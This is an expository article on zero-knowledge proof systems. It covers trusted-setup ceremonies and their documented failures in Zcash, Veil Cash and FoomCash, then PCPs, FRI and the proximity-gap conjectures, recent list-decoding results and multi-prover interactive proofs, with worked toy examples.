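2. They publish gᵖ = 8 as evidence. Anyone can then check with a pairing that the new second element has the old exponent times p, since e(16, 2) = e(9, 8), and that the third has the square of the new exponent, since e(9, 2) = e(16, 16).
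3. They destroy p and pass the string on.

The final τ is the product of everyone's secrets. If one participant picked theirs at random and destroyed it, every nonzero value of τ is equally likely to the others, even if they all conspire. Checking each step prevents a participant from discarding the string and starting again with a τ they know. arnaucube's *Implementing the powers of tau contributor* lists empty elements among the things to reject. A contribution with secret p = 0 would make τ = 0, which everyone would know.

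Groth16's setup ceremony has two phases. The first generates the powers of τ, which any circuit up to a certain size can use. The second is specific to one circuit, and its participants multiply their secrets into δ. *Perpetual Powers of Tau* describes a first phase that never closes, so each project can take the latest string and run only its own second phase.

Six people took part in Zcash's first ceremony, in 2016. They worked in different places, on computers that never connected to a network, and used DVDs to move data on and off them. Edward Snowden took part under the name John Dobbertin, as he revealed in 2022. The protocol fixed the list of participants in advance, and all of them had to take part until the end, so the ceremony could not have included many more people.

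In 2017 Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers published the Powers of Tau protocol, in which participants contribute in turn and can then leave. Zcash used it to generate its next reference string, which was ready in 2018. About 90 people contributed to each phase.

Ethereum's 2023 ceremony collected more than 140,000 contributions to generate KZG parameters for commitments to the data that rollups post on Ethereum. Most participants used a web page that required an Ethereum or GitHub login to limit spam and took randomness from their mouse movements and typed text. A web page is much easier to attack than a disconnected computer, but an attacker would have had to learn every participant's secret.

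One honest participant protects only those who can confirm that this participant's secret went into the final string. If the coordinator publishes a string made from their own secret and nobody checks it against the record, the honest contributions provide no protection. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) argues that either every end-user or every participant must verify the final string, and describes simple attacks that work if they don't. The protocol's designers had expected the coordinator and interested outsiders to verify it, and estimated that checking one update for a circuit with about two million multiplications could take 55 minutes.

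Baghery proposes a much faster method that checks many equations at once. For example, a verifier can give every equation a random weight and test the sum, instead of testing each power of τ against the previous one. A single wrong power then goes undetected only if the weights cancel the error. When a check fails, a recursive version helps find the participant responsible.

### The elements that should not have existed

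Zcash's first reference string had a flaw that the participants' honesty could not have prevented. Zcash launched with a variant of Pinocchio that Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa, Eran Tromer and Madars Virza described in 2014. The variant's verifier adds a public part, which it computes from the public inputs, to a private part from the proof. To restrict what goes into the private part, the verifier also requires a copy of it multiplied by a secret number. The prover can make this copy only from elements that the string also supplies in multiplied form.

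The published setup algorithm for the BCTV variant of Pinocchio mistakenly produced copies of the public-input elements multiplied by a secret factor. Suppose that the public part of a valid proof contributes 6 and the private part 3. A forger who wants to claim a different public input, which contributes 2, adds the missing 4 to the private part and uses the extra elements to make the matching multiplied copy. The sum is still 9, so the verifier accepts. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that a forger could turn one valid proof into a proof for any public input. In Zcash, an attacker could have used this flaw to create unlimited counterfeit money.

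Gabizon, then a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. According to *Zcash Discloses Vulnerability That Could Have Allowed ‘Infinite Counterfeit’ Cryptocurrency* (Hackett, 2019), he was preparing for a conference in Curaçao the next day and tidying up his talk about the ceremony.

The software that Zcash users ran left out the extra elements, but the public transcript of the ceremony contained them. Electric Coin Company (2019) recounts that the company took the transcript offline and pretended to have deleted it by accident. Only four people knew the truth. They fixed the flaw on 28 October 2018 by moving the affected payments to Groth16 with new parameters, as part of an already planned upgrade. They told two other affected projects about the flaw in November, without the details, and told the public on 5 February 2019. The company rebuilt the transcript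 from the participants' DVDs after more than eight months, during which newcomers could not check the ceremony.

Rekt News' *Default Settings* dates the fix to 2021, but the company's timeline and the official vulnerability record, NIST's *CVE-2019-7167* (2019), both rule that out.

Electric Coin Company believes that nobody exploited the flaw, because few people had the necessary skill or had downloaded the transcript, and because it found no sign of an attack on the blockchain. It also watched the total in the private pool, which would fall below zero if people withdrew more than they had put in. This test can't detect a forger who took less than the honest users had left there. The flaw never put the privacy of payments at risk.

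The error went unnoticed for years because the 2014 paper gave no security proof of its own and relied on the system's similarity to Pinocchio. Parno (2015) had already found a different error in the same system, described in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, but missed this one. Zcash's cryptographers also missed it when they wrote a proof in 2017, and a scheme in Fuchsbauer's paper inherited it.

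### The step that nobody ran

Two smaller projects lost their funds in February 2026 because they had skipped the second phase of their setup. Both used snarkjs, a popular tool for Groth16. When snarkjs creates the keys for a new circuit, it sets γ and δ to the same fixed element as a placeholder, and the first contribution to the second phase multiplies δ by a random number. Without that contribution, γ and δ remained equal.

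zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* explains the attack. If γ = δ, the last two terms of the verification equation combine into e(vkₓ + C, γ), where the plus sign stands for the group operation. The forger computes vkₓ for any public inputs they like and sets C = −vkₓ, so the combined term disappears. All that remains is e(A, B) = e(α, β), which they satisfy by copying A = α and B = β from the public verification key. In exponents, with α = 2, β = 3, x = 6 and both γ and δ equal to 1, the proof (2, 3, −6) gives 6 = 6 + 6 − 6. The forger needs neither a witness nor any secret from the setup.

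Veil Cash was a privacy pool where users deposited 0.1 ETH at a time and later withdrew it with a proof that they had made some deposit. Around 20 February, someone used forged proofs to make 29 withdrawals in a single transaction, emptying one pool of 2.9 ETH. zkSecurity's summary gives the loss as 5 ETH, but its detailed account gives 2.9. The larger number may include the 2.025 ETH that, according to Rekt News, the security firm Decurity rescued from the other pools. The attacker later returned the 2.9 ETH.

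On 26 February two parties used the same method on FoomCash, a lottery that ran on Ethereum and on Base, a cheaper network connected to it. Decurity emptied the Ethereum contract to keep thieves from doing so, and returned most of the money within hours. On Base, a zkSecurity employee known as duha claimed an open bounty that let anyone keep whatever they could take. Rekt News' *The Unfinished Proof* (2026) reports that the FoomCash team first demanded 90% of the Base money back, then gave in. An early press report, reposted by the exchange MEXC, had blamed the Base withdrawals on a malicious attacker. zkSecurity isn't a neutral source about its own employee, but Rekt News gives the same account of the bounty.

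The reported sums also differ:

- QuillAudits' *FoomCash $1.6M Exploit* (2026) counts more than $1.3 million on Ethereum and $316,000 on Base.
- The report on MEXC gives about $1.83 million and $427,000, or $2.26 million in total.
- Rekt News reaches the same total from $1.84 million returned, a $100,000 fee for Decurity and a $320,000 bounty.
- zkSecurity gives $1.4 million in one place and $1.5 million in another.

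Different token prices probably explain most of this. The 24.3 trillion FOOM tokens in the press report match the sum of zkSecurity's figures for the two networks. About 19% of the tokens were on Base, close to Base's share of the dollar amounts in both the press report and QuillAudits' count, so the press report and QuillAudits seem to value the same tokens at different prices.

zkSecurity considers these the first known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits. Anyone could have prevented them by noticing that two values in a public key were identical. Veil Cash's auditors had not examined the verifier because it was outside the scope of their work. The security firm Dedaub then searched many blockchains for other verifiers with equal values and found none with significant funds. But such a search can't detect a second phase with only one participant. The two values would then differ, and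 that person could still forge proofs if they had kept their secret.

### Systems with one setup, or none

Groth16 requires a new second phase for every circuit, and again whenever a developer changes the circuit. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) introduced a proof system that avoids this with a universal string. One string of powers of τ works for every circuit up to a certain size, and a preparation step that uses no secrets adapts it to a particular circuit. The string is also updatable. Anyone who distrusts it can multiply in a secret of their own and use the result, although proofs made with the old string won't verify with the new one. PLONK's proofs, however, are about four times as long as Groth16's. Sefranek, in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, reports finding and fixing a flaw in the original design's zero knowledge, for which *PLONK* gave only an informal argument.

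Other systems, called transparent, need no secret setup. Some use hash functions, and others use group elements that anyone can derive by hashing. Transparent proofs are usually longer or slower to check. These systems remove the toxic waste, but soundness can still fail for other reasons. Zcash's newest private pool, Orchard, went live in May 2022 with a transparent system, Halo 2. Bitcoinist's *Zcash Bug Could Have Minted Unlimited ZEC Undetected* (2026) reported that a missing constraint in Orchard's circuit would have let an attacker create unlimited money. The security engineer Taylor Hornby found the flaw on 29 May 2026 with the help of an AI model, and developers fixed it within days. As in 2018, the people who disclosed it thought an earlier attack unlikely but could not rule it out.

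### Privacy after a malicious setup

A dishonest setup always threatens soundness, and it can also threaten privacy, depending on the system and on what the prover checks. Suppose Alice sells Bob the solution to a Sudoku puzzle and proves before he pays that her encrypted file contains it. Bob generates the string, because Alice could cheat him if she knew the trapdoor. In 2017 Matteo Campanelli, Rosario Gennaro, Steven Goldfeder and Luca Nizzardo showed that in an existing implementation, Bob could publish a malformed string and learn something about the solution from Alice's proof without paying.

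Fuchsbauer's remedy is for Alice to check the string with pairings before she uses it. She can confirm that its elements have the right structure, but not that the secrets were destroyed. The check requires four additional elements in the string for the version of Pinocchio that Bob attacked, but none for Groth16.

The proof that this protects Alice can't rely on a simulator that makes its own string, because Bob has already made the string. Fuchsbauer instead assumes that an extractor can obtain τ from any program that outputs g, g^τ and g^(τ²). The simulator extracts τ from Bob's program and uses it as the trapdoor. For Groth16, it has to extract a second value as well. This is a strong assumption. Witness indistinguishability, a weaker guarantee, holds without it but doesn't help Alice, because a proper Sudoku has only one solution.

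Fuchsbauer also argues informally that Zcash payments would have stayed anonymous even if all the participants in the first ceremony had conspired. They could have counterfeited coins but not traced other people's payments. The keys at Veil Cash and FoomCash also preserved anonymity. Honest Groth16 proofs have the same distribution as simulated ones for any nonzero δ, including the placeholder, so a withdrawal still didn't reveal which deposit it came from.

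## Short proofs checked in a few random places

A prover can make a proof short using only a hash function, which needs no trusted setup. It writes a very long proof, publishes a short hash of it, and opens only the few places that the verifier picks at random. This works only if an error anywhere in the long proof affects many places. An error in an ordinary witness may affect only one place, such as a single edge of a colouring.

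### Spreading every error

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) is a string that the verifier checks by tossing coins and reading only the places the coins select. In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, and then Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, proved the PCP theorem, which grew out of research on proofs with several provers. By this theorem, every NP statement has a PCP of polynomial length that the verifier can check by reading a fixed number of bits, however long the statement is. A correct proof of a true statement always passes. If the statement is false, every string fails with at least some fixed probability.

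An equivalent form of the theorem is that any graph can be efficiently turned into a larger one that has a three-colouring if the original does. If the original does not, every colouring of the new graph has faults on at least a fixed fraction of its edges. If that fraction were 1%, checking 2,759 random edges would bring the soundness error below 2⁻⁴⁰ for a graph of any size. Without this transformation, a million-edge graph needs almost 28 million rounds. Irit Dinur's 2006 proof uses graphs whose edges carry more general conditions. Each step roughly doubles the fraction of violated conditions while the graph grows only by a constant factor, so about twenty steps raise that fraction from one in a million to a constant.

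A simpler PCP from the original proof shows what an error-spreading encoding looks like. Take the secret values a = 6, b = 1 and t = 36 from the earlier example of a small program, which satisfy b² − b = 0, a² − t = 0 and bt − 9b = 27 in the field of 101 elements. The prover writes two tables. The table of sums has an entry for every choice of three weights, and contains the sum of a, b and t with those weights. The table of products does the same for the nine products aa, ab, at and so on, so it has an entry for every choice of nine weights. The verifier then makes two checks:

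1. It picks random weights, say 2, 3 and 1, and reads 12 + 3 + 36 = 51 in the table of sums. The square of this sum is itself a weighted sum of the nine products, with weights 4, 6, 2, 6, 9, 3, 2, 3 and 1. The verifier reads that entry in the table of products and checks that it is 51², which is 76.
2. It combines the three equations with random weights, say 5, 2 and 3. The result is 5b² + 2a² + 3bt − 32b − 2t = 81. The products add up to 84 and the rest to 98, so the verifier reads one entry in each table and checks that 84 + 98 is 81 modulo 101.

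If the prover's values violate even one equation, the combined equation holds for only one in 101 choices of weights. A cheating prover might also fill the tables with numbers that aren't weighted sums of any one set of values. The verifier therefore picks random r and s and checks that the entry for r + s is the sum of the entries for r and s. A table that nearly always passes this check agrees almost everywhere with a table of weighted sums.

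The drawback of this encoding is its size. For a witness of three numbers, the table of products has 101⁹ entries, about 10¹⁸. According to ZKProof, the full theorem uses this encoding only for very short statements. It uses low-degree polynomials for the rest.

The prover can also avoid writing the tables down. If cryptography forces it to answer every question with a weighted sum of fixed numbers, the verifier needs only three answers and does not have to test a table. Systems such as Groth16 work this way, but they require pairings and a trusted setup.

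### Committing to the long proof

In 1992 Joe Kilian turned PCPs into short interactive arguments using Ralph Merkle's hash tree. To build a Merkle tree over eight entries, the prover hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and keeps hashing pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To open the third entry, the prover sends it with the hash of the fourth entry, the combined hash of the first two, and the combined hash of the last four. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one it received earlier. Opening an entry to a different value would require a collision in the hash function.

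Kilian's protocol takes four messages:

1. The verifier picks a collision-resistant hash function.
2. The prover writes the PCP and sends the root of its Merkle tree.
3. The verifier sends the coin tosses that select the places to read.
4. The prover opens those places, and the verifier checks the hashes and runs the PCP test.

Suppose the PCP is 2⁴⁰ bits long, or 137 gigabytes, and each test reads three bits and catches a false statement half the time. For a soundness error of 2⁻¹²⁸ the verifier needs 128 tests, which read 384 bits in total. Each bit comes with 40 hashes of 32 bytes, so the prover sends about 490 kilobytes. Doubling the length of the PCP adds only 12 kilobytes.

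Silvio Micali made the argument non-interactive in 1994 by replacing the verifier's coin tosses with a hash of the statement and the root, as in the Fiat-Shamir transform. An extractor can recover the long proof by rewinding the prover and asking for new places until it has seen enough of them.

The verifier must choose new places for every proof. ZKProof explains that if the verifier reuses a secret set of places, the prover can change a few entries in a valid proof, see whether the verifier still accepts, and gradually learn which places it reads. A bigger obstacle in practice is that the best classical PCPs are complicated and take the prover a great deal of computation to write.

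### Opening places without revealing the witness

Even a few opened entries can reveal parts of a witness. To prevent this, the prover adds a random mask that is zero at the points that encode the witness. The prover can also add a random mask in sum-check.

Suppose the witness is the pair 3 and 4, stored as the values of 3 + X at 0 and 1. The prover picks random s and u and adds the mask (s + uX)·X(X − 1), which is zero at 0 and 1. Its table contains only the values at other places. At 2 the mask is 2(s + 2u), and at 5 it is 20(s + 5u). Every pair of mask values comes from exactly one choice of s and u, so two opened entries are uniformly random whatever the witness is. Three opened entries would give the verifier an equation relating the two secret numbers. The prover therefore uses as many random coefficients as places it will open, and opens no more.

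The hashes can also reveal entries that the prover has not opened. To open an entry, the prover reveals the hash of its neighbour. If the neighbour is a single bit, the verifier can hash 0 and 1 and see which one matches. The prover prevents this by adding a different long random string to each entry before hashing it.

### Why a short proof has to be an argument

A prover with unlimited computing power could find collisions in the hash function and cheat Kilian's verifier. A better design almost certainly can't prevent this. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad showed in 1998 that if a problem has an interactive proof in which the two parties exchange c bits in total, a randomised algorithm can solve it in time about 2 to the power of a constant times c. The algorithm goes through all conversations of that length, estimates how likely the verifier is to send each message, and calculates how often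 the best possible prover would succeed. If the verifier is public-coin and c counts only the prover's bits, the exponent grows by a factor of log c.

A proof for three-colouring whose length grew as a power of the logarithm of the graph's size would therefore give an algorithm much faster than any known one. Goldreich, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson extended the evidence to verifiers with secret coins in 2002. They showed that if the prover sends only c bits, false statements also have proofs with a fixed number of rounds, in which the verifier's work is exponential only in c. For an NP-complete problem and a logarithmic c, this would collapse the polynomial hierarchy.

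This reasoning doesn't apply to arguments. Convincing conversations about false statements do exist, so an algorithm that finds one learns nothing.

The strength of this evidence depends on how hard NP problems are. The exponential time hypothesis is that deciding whether a logical formula with three variables per clause is satisfiable takes time exponential in the number of variables. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic each said one of their AI models had disproved it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are helping to organise an independent review. If the claims hold up, the case against proofs slightly shorter than the witness weakens. The case against proofs of a few kilobytes for huge statements would hardly change, because such proofs would imply much faster algorithms than disproving the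 hypothesis does.

### What a one-message argument has to assume

Kilian's argument needs only collision resistance, whereas Micali's one-message version relies on a random oracle. Gentry and Wichs's theorem about falsifiable assumptions explains why the one-message version needs so much more. It rules out security proofs that use a reduction, which is an efficient program that breaks the assumption when given access to any successful forger.

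Suppose no efficient test can tell a source of true statements from a source of false ones, as with the outputs of a pseudorandom generator and random strings. An honest program can easily produce a true statement with a valid short proof. Because the proof is short, a forger with unlimited computing power can find a string to attach to a false statement so that the pair looks just like the honest program's output. The reduction is efficient, so it can't tell the forger from the honest program and must also break the assumption when it uses the honest program. Since the reduction and the honest program are both efficient, the assumption was false to begin with.

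Groth16 avoids this obstacle because its assumption about how forgers combine group elements isn't falsifiable. In 2024 Brent Waters and David Wu also avoided the obstacle by letting the reduction run for more than polynomial time, but their proof assumes very strong program obfuscation.

### FRI, a test by folding

The easiest way to make PCPs more efficient is to let the prover write them in stages. In an interactive oracle proof (IOP), the prover sends a long table, the verifier replies with a random challenge, and the prover sends another table that depends on the challenge. After a fixed number of these rounds, the verifier reads a few places in each table. Yael Kalai and Ran Raz had earlier studied proofs with a single table followed by an interactive exchange between prover and verifier. Eli Ben-Sasson, Alessandro Chiesa and Nicholas Spooner, and independently Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum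 and Ron Rothblum, introduced the general version in 2016. The prover commits to each table with its own Merkle tree, and hashes can replace the verifier's challenges.

In the most common systems, each table is supposed to contain the values of a low-degree polynomial. The verifier has to test this, because a prover could write down anything. Reading a few entries can't rule out a handful of wrong ones, so the test aims to show only that the table is close to the values of such a polynomial. Most systems use a test called FRI, designed by Ben-Sasson, Iddo Bentov, Yinon Horesh and Michael Riabzev.

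Suppose Alice's polynomial is f(X) = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 4X³. Her table contains its values at sixteen places in the field of 101 elements: ±1, ±2, ±3, ±4, ±10, ±20, ±30 and ±40. The test works as follows:

1. Alice commits to the table of f.
2. Bob sends a random challenge, say 2. Alice splits f into its even powers, 3 + 2Y, and its odd powers, 5 + 4Y, where Y stands for X². She adds twice the odd part to the even part, which gives 13 + 10Y. She commits to a table of this polynomial at the squares of the old places. There are only eight squares, because x and −x have the same one.
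3. Bob sends another challenge, say 5. Alice folds again, which gives 13 + 5 × 10 = 63, and sends this constant.
4. Bob picks a random place, say 3, and checks the folds. He asks for f(3) = 144 and f(−3) = −102, which the table stores as 43 and 100. Half their sum is 21, the value of the even part at 9. Half their difference, divided by 3, is 41, the value of the odd part. So the folded table must contain 21 + 2 × 41 = 103, stored as 2, at the place 9. Alice's table does, since 13 + 90 = 103.
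5. He repeats the check one level down. The folded table contains 103 at 9 and −77 at −9. Half the sum is 13, half the difference divided by 9 is 10, and 13 + 5 × 10 is 63, as Alice said.

Each fold halves both the table and the number of coefficients, so a polynomial with a million coefficients takes twenty folds. If Alice's table doesn't come from a cubic, honest folding almost always gives a final table that isn't constant. She must then cheat in some fold, and Bob's checks catch her if he starts from a place the cheating affects. To prove the value of f at a point, she can run the same test on the quotient that KZG uses.

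ZKProof puts the typical size of IOP-based proofs at 100 to 200 kilobytes, compared with one or two kilobytes for systems that use groups. But there is no known quantum attack that breaks IOP-based proofs.

### How many places to check

The number of places Bob has to check depends on how far a cheater's table is from that of a low-degree polynomial. This distance is the smallest fraction of entries the cheater would have to change to get the table of a polynomial of the permitted degree. If the distance is δ and folding doesn't reduce it, the cheater passes each check with probability about 1 − δ.

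The rate is the number of coefficients divided by the length of the table, here 4/16 or 1/4. A cubic can go through any four points, so every table agrees with some cubic in at least four of the sixteen places. The distance is thus never more than 3/4, or 1 minus the rate, a limit that coding theorists call capacity. A check at rate 1/4 therefore adds at most two bits of security, dividing the cheater's chances by at most four.

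To rely on those two bits, Bob has to know that folding doesn't bring a bad table closer to a polynomial. A fold combines two tables u and v into u + zv, where z is a random challenge. *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025) says, roughly, that there is a proximity gap if u and v must both be close to low-degree polynomials whenever enough of the combinations u + zv are close. A Reed–Solomon code is the set of tables of such polynomials. In 2020, several of the same researchers proved a gap up to the Johnson bound, a distance of 1 minus the square root of the rate, and conjectured that it extends to capacity. Designers of many deployed systems chose parameters as if the conjecture were true.

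At rate 1/4, the difference looks like this for 100 bits of security. The size column assumes a polynomial with 2²⁰ coefficients, for which each check takes about 8 kilobytes of hashes and values:

| Basis | Distance | Bits per check | Checks | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof, where only one polynomial can be close | 3/8 | 0.68 | 148 | 1,200 kB |
| Proof, up to the Johnson bound | 1/2 | 1 | 100 | 800 kB |
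| Conjecture, up to capacity | 3/4 | 2 | 50 | 400 kB |

Real systems make the proofs smaller by folding several times per table. STIR, a successor to FRI, also lowers the rate from one table to the next. For example, it can reduce the number of coefficients by a factor of four while only halving the table, so the rate goes from 1/4 to 1/8 to 1/16. Under the Johnson bound, a check gives 1 bit of security in the first table, 1.5 in the second and 2 in the third, so the later tables need only 67 and 50 checks. WHIR uses the same idea and also works as a commitment to multilinear polynomials, which makes it useful for sum-check.

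### The conjecture fails near capacity

In one week in November 2025, three papers showed that the conjecture is false as stated. Benjamin Diamond and Angus Gruen wrote one, and Ben-Sasson and colleagues wrote another. The third, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), disproved the versions behind FRI, its variant DEEP-FRI, STIR and WHIR.

The gap can fail close to capacity. Suppose u and v are random tables with 16 entries each. A random table matches some cubic at six given places with probability 1/101², because the cubic through four of the points must also pass through the other two. There are 8,008 ways to choose six places, so about half of the combinations u + zv agree with some cubic at six places. But the probability that u and v both match cubics at the same six places is less than one in 10,000. This small field therefore has no gap at a distance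 of 10/16.

The problem shrinks in a larger field. If the field has 2¹²⁸ elements and the tables are long, the same count causes trouble only at distances above about 74.4%, just below the capacity of 75%. Each check then gives 1.96 bits instead of 2, so Bob needs 51 checks instead of 50.

The practical damage was therefore limited. Mohnblatt (2025), in *Proximity Gaps*, estimated that moving to the nearest parameters that nobody had refuted would make proofs 2–3% longer. Returning to the Johnson bound, where the mathematical guarantees still held, would roughly double the proof size and the verifier's time. The prover's time would hardly change in either case.

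Crites and Stewart proposed weaker conjectures, and proved that a strong form of the proximity gap would also settle the list-decoding problem, an older question in coding theory about how far a table can be from the nearest polynomials before too many of them are equally plausible. Krachun, Kazanin and Haböck (2026), in *Failure of proximity gaps close to capacity*, later narrowed the uncertain region further by finding counterexamples over prime fields whose distance from capacity shrinks only like 1/log n, where n is the length of the table. Goyal and Guruswami (2025), in *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*, proved gaps up to capacity for tables with random places. FRI can't use random places, because folding needs x and −x in pairs.

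### Targets and a prize

The Ethereum Foundation, which funds the development of the Ethereum blockchain, wants validators to check short proofs of blocks instead of re-running every transaction. Anyone who could forge such a proof could create money from nothing. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum Foundation refocuses to security over speed*, the foundation announced on 18 December 2025 that proving was now fast enough, and set targets for security that doesn't depend on conjectures:

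- by the end of February 2026, every team enters its system into a shared calculator of security levels, soundcalc;
- by the end of May, at least 100 bits of provable security, with proofs of at most 600 kilobytes;
- by the end of the year, 128 bits and at most 300 kilobytes, with a formal argument that the system's way of combining proofs is sound.

The foundation also offered a Proximity Prize for proving or disproving the conjectures, worth $1 million according to the podcast Zero Knowledge. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the challenges. In August 2026 the foundation opened a public competition, better.codes, in which people used AI agents to raise the proven security of one system towards 128 bits. The proof checker Lean verified every submission. The foundation acknowledged in its announcement, *Raising machine-checked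 security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026), that deployed systems still had the full 128 bits of security claimed for them only if the conjectures were true.

### Claimed solutions in 2026

One competitor, nasqret, submitted a proof that went about ten entries beyond the Johnson bound for a table of 262,144 entries at rate 1/2. Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed the idea into a general theorem in *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity*. They had help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and say they verified the results themselves.

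Their method improves on an algorithm that Venkatesan Guruswami and Madhu Sudan published in 1999. Given a table of length n, the older algorithm looks for every polynomial f with k coefficients that matches the table in at least A places. It finds a nonzero polynomial Q(X, Y) with a root of high multiplicity m at each point of the table. Wherever f matches the table, Q(X, f(X)) also has a root of multiplicity m. If f matches in A places, Q(X, f(X)) has more roots, counted with multiplicity, than its degree allows, so it is zero everywhere and the algorithm can find f by factoring Q. Q has about m²A²/2k coefficients and must meet about nm²/2 conditions, so a suitable Q exists if A is greater than √(nk), which is the Johnson bound.

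The new algorithm adds variables to Q that stand for the derivatives of f. The table doesn't contain these derivatives, but Taylor's formula relates them to the value of f at each place, so the algorithm needs fewer conditions. With one derivative it needs about half as many, and at low rates A can fall to about √(nk/2). With enough derivatives, A comes arbitrarily close to k, the capacity limit.

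Days after the preprint appeared, Jeronimo (2026) claimed in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* that the same approach also proves the proximity gap over prime fields. The paper is unreviewed, but other experts have since examined the argument. Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) wrote simpler proofs of both results in *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, which makes a serious error less likely. They needed long conversations with Anthropic's Claude to understand the originals. Chai and Fan (2026) had earlier announced proofs half the size in *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius*, but that claim has less support because their result is unconditional only for attackers whose inputs are sparse.

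These theorems don't contradict the counterexamples, because they fix a distance below capacity and then consider long tables, while the counterexamples get closer to capacity as the tables grow. The theorems don't yet help real systems because their bound on the number of bad challenges is too large. The bound is the table length n raised to a power that grows with the number of derivatives, and the field must be much larger than this bound. At rate 1/4, halfway between the Johnson bound and capacity, the formula in Harsha and colleagues' proof requires more than 2⁴⁰ derivatives. With a table of 2²² entries, even n⁶ exceeds the size of a field with 2¹²⁸ elements.

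Better analysis may reduce these numbers, but the Johnson bound is a real barrier for some codes, as Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026) proved in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes*. In fields where 1 + 1 = 0, they constructed tables at rate 1/4 that have more than polynomially many polynomials within a distance just over 1/2. Their tables use every element of the field as a place, whereas proof systems use a small part of a large field, so the result doesn't directly give an attack. Over prime fields, they found tables at rate about 1/3 that are equally close, at distance about 1/2, to at least n different polynomials. This refutes a conjecture that the number stays constant.

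For now, a team that wants provable security must rely on the Johnson bound. At rate 1/4, 128 bits of security then takes 128 checks in the first table instead of 64. This makes the foundation's 300-kilobyte limit hard to meet with plain FRI. CryptoSlate reports that WHIR's proofs are about 1.95 times smaller than those of older schemes at this security level.

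## Questioning two provers who cannot talk to each other

Proofs based on hash functions need no trusted setup, but they still assume that nobody can find collisions. With a single prover, perfect zero-knowledge proofs for all of NP almost certainly don't exist, and computational ones require one-way functions if NP is hard. In 1988 cryptographers knew only a few candidate one-way functions, nearly all from number theory. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) replaced the hardness assumption with a physical one, that two provers can't communicate once the verifier starts questioning them. The provers may agree on any strategy beforehand. In this model every NP statement has a perfect zero-knowledge proof that is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power.

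They compared the verifier to an interrogator who keeps two suspects in separate rooms and checks their joint alibi. As a practical use, they imagined a bank customer with two cards and a cash machine that keeps the cards from communicating once they are inserted.

### A commitment shared by two provers

Suppose the provers are Alice and Carol, and the verifier is Bob. Alice can commit to a bit m, and Carol can open the commitment later:

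1. Beforehand, Alice and Carol agree on a random number r from 0 to 2, say 2.
2. Bob tosses a coin and sends the result c to Alice.
3. Alice sends m + r modulo 3 if c is 0, and m − r modulo 3 if c is 1. If m = 1 and c = 1, she sends 1 − 2, which is 2.
4. To open the commitment, Carol tells Bob that r is 2. He computes 2 + 2 = 4, which is 1 modulo 3.

Alice's message gives Bob no information about m, because r is random and each message is equally likely for m = 0 and m = 1. To make Bob read 0 instead of 1, Carol must claim that r is 0 if the coin was 0 and 1 if the coin was 1. She hasn't seen the coin, so she is right half the time. If Alice commits to the same bit 40 times with new values of r and new coins, Carol succeeds with probability 2⁻⁴⁰.

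Alice could also cheat by sending some other number. Carol would then need one value, r₀, to open the commitment as 0 and another, r₁, to open it as 1. Both values work for c = 0 only if r₀ = r₁ + 1, and for c = 1 only if r₀ = r₁ − 1. These equations can't both hold modulo 3, so the provers can prepare for at most one result of the coin toss.

A single committer would know c and, with unlimited computing power, could search for a second opening. Carol can't, because she doesn't know c.

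Ben-Or and colleagues used these commitments in Blum's proof that a graph has a Hamiltonian tour. Alice shuffles the labels of the graph and commits to a table showing which pairs of vertices have an edge. Bob then tosses another coin and sends the result to Carol. Depending on the result, she opens either everything, which shows that the table describes the right graph, or only the entries along the tour.

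The simulator for this proof plays both provers, so it sees Bob's coins and can open any commitment as 0 or 1. Because it doesn't have to guess Bob's question or rewind him, the protocol stays perfectly zero-knowledge when many copies run in parallel. Bob still learns nothing about the witness if Alice and Carol can talk, though they may then be able to fool him.

### Why two provers can prove more

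Separating the provers also lets Bob check much larger claims. *MIP\*=RE* (Ji, Natarajan and colleagues, 2020) explains cross-examination with a test of how well a graph's vertices can be divided into two groups so that edges run between the groups. Suppose Alice and Carol claim they can colour a ring of five vertices with two colours so that neighbours always differ. Bob picks a random edge and sends each prover one of its two ends, chosen separately at random. Their answers must match if they get the same vertex and differ if they get different ones.

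A single prover who saw both questions would always pass. Alice and Carol each see only one, so the best they can do is agree on a colouring in advance. Any two-colouring of a ring of five vertices has at least one edge whose ends are the same colour. Half the time Bob sends them both the same vertex, and they pass. Otherwise he sends them the two ends of an edge, and they pass at most four times in five. Overall they pass at most 90% of the time, so their chance of passing 200 rounds in a row is below one in a billion.

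Ben-Or and colleagues credit Lance Fortnow, John Rompel and Michael Sipser with observing that separated provers act like a huge table whose entries are fixed before Bob asks anything. Bob can read any entry without storing the table. Unlike a table, a single prover can adapt its answers to earlier questions. To use Alice as a table, Bob asks her for several entries and asks Carol for one of them, chosen at random. If Alice adapts an answer to the other questions, Carol's answer may not match hers.

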